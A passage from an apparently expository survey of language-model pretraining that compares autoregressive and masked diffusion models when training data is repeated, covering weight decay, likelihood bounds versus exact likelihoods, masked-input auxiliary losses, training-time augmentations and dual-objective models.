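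However, Xu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of passes only for the autoregressive models. For diffusion, they reused the resulting weight decay and left the other settings unchanged, so a full search might lower diffusion's loss further. In the autoregressive model with 257 million weights, the stronger recipe also used a learning rate five times as high and 16 passes instead of 8, so weight decay may not account for all of the improvement from 3.88 to 3.42.

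### Comparing a bound with an exact loss

The autoregressive losses in the table are exact negative log-likelihoods, while the diffusion losses are only upper bounds on the diffusion models' negative log-likelihoods. If the diffusion loss is lower, as with 3.60 against 3.88, the diffusion model must predict the held-out text better. If it is higher, as with 3.48 against 3.42, either model could be better, because the diffusion model's exact value could be below 3.42.

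*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) introduced the exact likelihood that Wang and colleagues later used, and scored the same diffusion models with both the bound and the exact likelihood. One model's perplexity was 22.98 by the bound and 21.86 exactly, a difference of 0.05 nats per token. Another model, trained on different text, scored 31.78 and 29.03, a difference of 0.09 nats. These were different models and data, but corrections of this size could erase the 0.06 gap at 257 million weights and reverse the 0.02 gap at 664 million. They would probably not close the 0.11 gap at 140 million.

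Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that, at the sizes tested, autoregressive and diffusion models reach roughly equal held-out loss when both are strongly regularised. Autoregressive training takes much less compute, since the model with 257 million weights needed 16 passes over the data, while the diffusion schedule for that size ran to 500. Diffusion's clear advantage is that it resists overfitting even with weak regularisation. The narrowing gap leaves open whether diffusion would move ahead in larger models, and Xu and colleagues did not repeat Ni and colleagues' tests with billions of unique tokens.

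### Masked inputs as an extra loss

Random masking still helps a well-regularised autoregressive model, though only a little. Xu and colleagues trained the network on both a clean text x and a masked copy x̃:

L = L_next(x) + 0.4 × L_next(x̃).

L_next is the ordinary next-token loss, and in both terms the model predicts the original tokens. For "The cat sat on the mat", the masked copy might be "The ___ sat ___ the mat", and the model would have to predict "mat" from "The ___ sat ___ the". The program draws a masking ratio between 0 and 50% for each text. After training, the model generates text as usual, without masks.

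With 1.4 billion weights and 100 million unique tokens, the extra loss lowered the average held-out loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317, or about 3% lower perplexity. The gain was only 0.006 with 72 million weights, but the method helped in every matched pair of runs at every size. It also helped on a dataset consisting mostly of code, for which Xu and colleagues had not tuned the settings. Each step requires two passes through the network instead of one, but training longer on clean text would probably not have given the same gain, because they had already tuned the number of passes over the data.

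The method was worth an estimated 1.3 times or so as much unique text when there were 200 to 400 million tokens, but this estimate depends on extrapolating the losses to infinitely large models. The evidence from language tests is weaker. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, but 45.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing. The second-largest gain, 2.2 points on science questions, was not much larger than the statistical uncertainty of each score.

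*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares masking with other ways of varying the task, using an autoregressive model with 150 million weights trained on 75 million tokens. The table gives the lowest held-out loss for ordinary next-token prediction after each kind of training.

| Change during training | Lowest loss |
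|---|---|
| None | 4.015 |
| Rearrange half the texts to put a middle piece last | 3.947 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a mask | 3.910 |
| Read half the texts from right to left | 3.910 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random tokens | 3.841 |
| Combine random tokens, right-to-left reading and predicting ahead | 3.805 |

Random tokens worked better than masks, perhaps because the model also has to identify which tokens are reliable. The benefit of reading from right to left fits Prabhudesai and colleagues' finding that extra prediction orders help. Predicting up to five places ahead helped only when the next token remained the most common target. When all five distances were equally likely, the lowest loss was 4.016. With a limit of two places, making both distances equally likely still helped, reducing the lowest loss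 to 3.890. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, so some of these gains might disappear with stronger regularisation.

### One model with both objectives

A single network can also learn both objectives at once. *Dual-objective Language Models* gives a share α of the training to next-token prediction and the rest to masked diffusion. In both modes, the network uses its output at one position to predict the token at the next position. Only the input and the attention rule differ between the modes. The experiments used 50 models with 470 million weights each. Every model was trained on 32 billion tokens, including repeats, with between 1 and 128 passes over the unique text.

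The models were tested on nine tasks, with scores rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100. After 128 passes over the training text, the best combined model scored 19.1 when used autoregressively, while the purely autoregressive model scored 9.4. The scores were 23.9 and 22.0 after 32 passes, and 26.9 and 26.1 with no repetition. For heavily repeated text, the paper recommends using next-token prediction for the equivalent of about 16 passes, which is an eighth of the training when there are 128 passes.

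Even without much repetition, the combined models filled masks better than models trained only on diffusion, with just a small share of diffusion training. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) reports a related benefit in a model with 8 billion weights. Adding a next-token loss to its diffusion training raised average accuracy on code and mathematics by 7.48%, the largest gain from any technique tested. The experiment did not test the effect of repeating data.

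The large gap at 128 passes probably overstates the benefit of combining the objectives. The autoregressive model had overfitted badly by the end of its run, so stopping earlier would have improved its score. All 50 models also used the usual weight decay of 0.1. Given Xu and colleagues' results, a fairer test would compare the combined model with an autoregressive one whose weight decay and number of passes had been tuned.
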